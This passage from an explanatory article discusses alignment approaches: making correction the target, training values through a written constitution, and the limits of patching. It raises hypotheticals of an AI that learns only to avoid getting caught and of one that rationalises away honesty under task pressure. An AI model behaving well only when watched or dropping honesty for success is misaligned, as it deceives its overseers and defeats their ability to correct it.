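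Making correction the main target, instead of flourishing, avoids this failure. If it works, people can keep fixing other mistakes as long as they notice them. Developers would still have to specify correction accurately, including who may make corrections and what counts as interfering with them. A mistake in that specification, like the fault in Viking 1's update, would affect the means of fixing everything else. A corrigible system would also follow bad instructions. A commenter worried about several governments or companies each having a superintelligence that obeyed only them.

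### Trained values and judgment

Developers could instead train a system to share their values or exercise good judgment, so that it rejects a loophole even without a rule against it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a set of written principles, relies on the model to understand words such as "helpful" and "harmful". If the model applies these words as people would, each principle acts as a very broad class patch.

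How broad a patch's effect is depends on what the system learns from training. Alexander compares the system to a child whose parents punish him for stealing biscuits. He may conclude that stealing is wrong, that biscuits are frightening or that he should avoid getting caught. All three lessons stop the thefts his parents would notice, so they can't tell from the biscuits which one he learned. Only the first is likely to stop him from stealing when he is older and nobody can punish him.

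Training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks may also work against training it to have good values. Alexander cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who compares such an AI to an honest businessman in a corrupt industry who loses money whenever he is honest. The businessman may not give up his principles outright, but he finds reasons why they don't apply to the current deal. Some people stay honest under such pressure, so Alexander considers lasting values possible but hard to produce.

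He finds it encouraging that bad behaviour learned in one kind of training doesn't seem to spread easily to very different settings. But the same might be true of good behaviour, in which case lessons about honesty in ordinary conversations would not necessarily carry over to an agent controlling a company's computers.

Trained judgment also doesn't remove the need for patching. When a model misjudges a case, its developers revise the written principles or the training data and train it again. This could still be much better than listing prohibitions, because one correction might settle thousands of cases that nobody had considered. But developers can check only a sample of those cases, and nobody has yet been able to check any in a system clearly more capable than the people correcting it.
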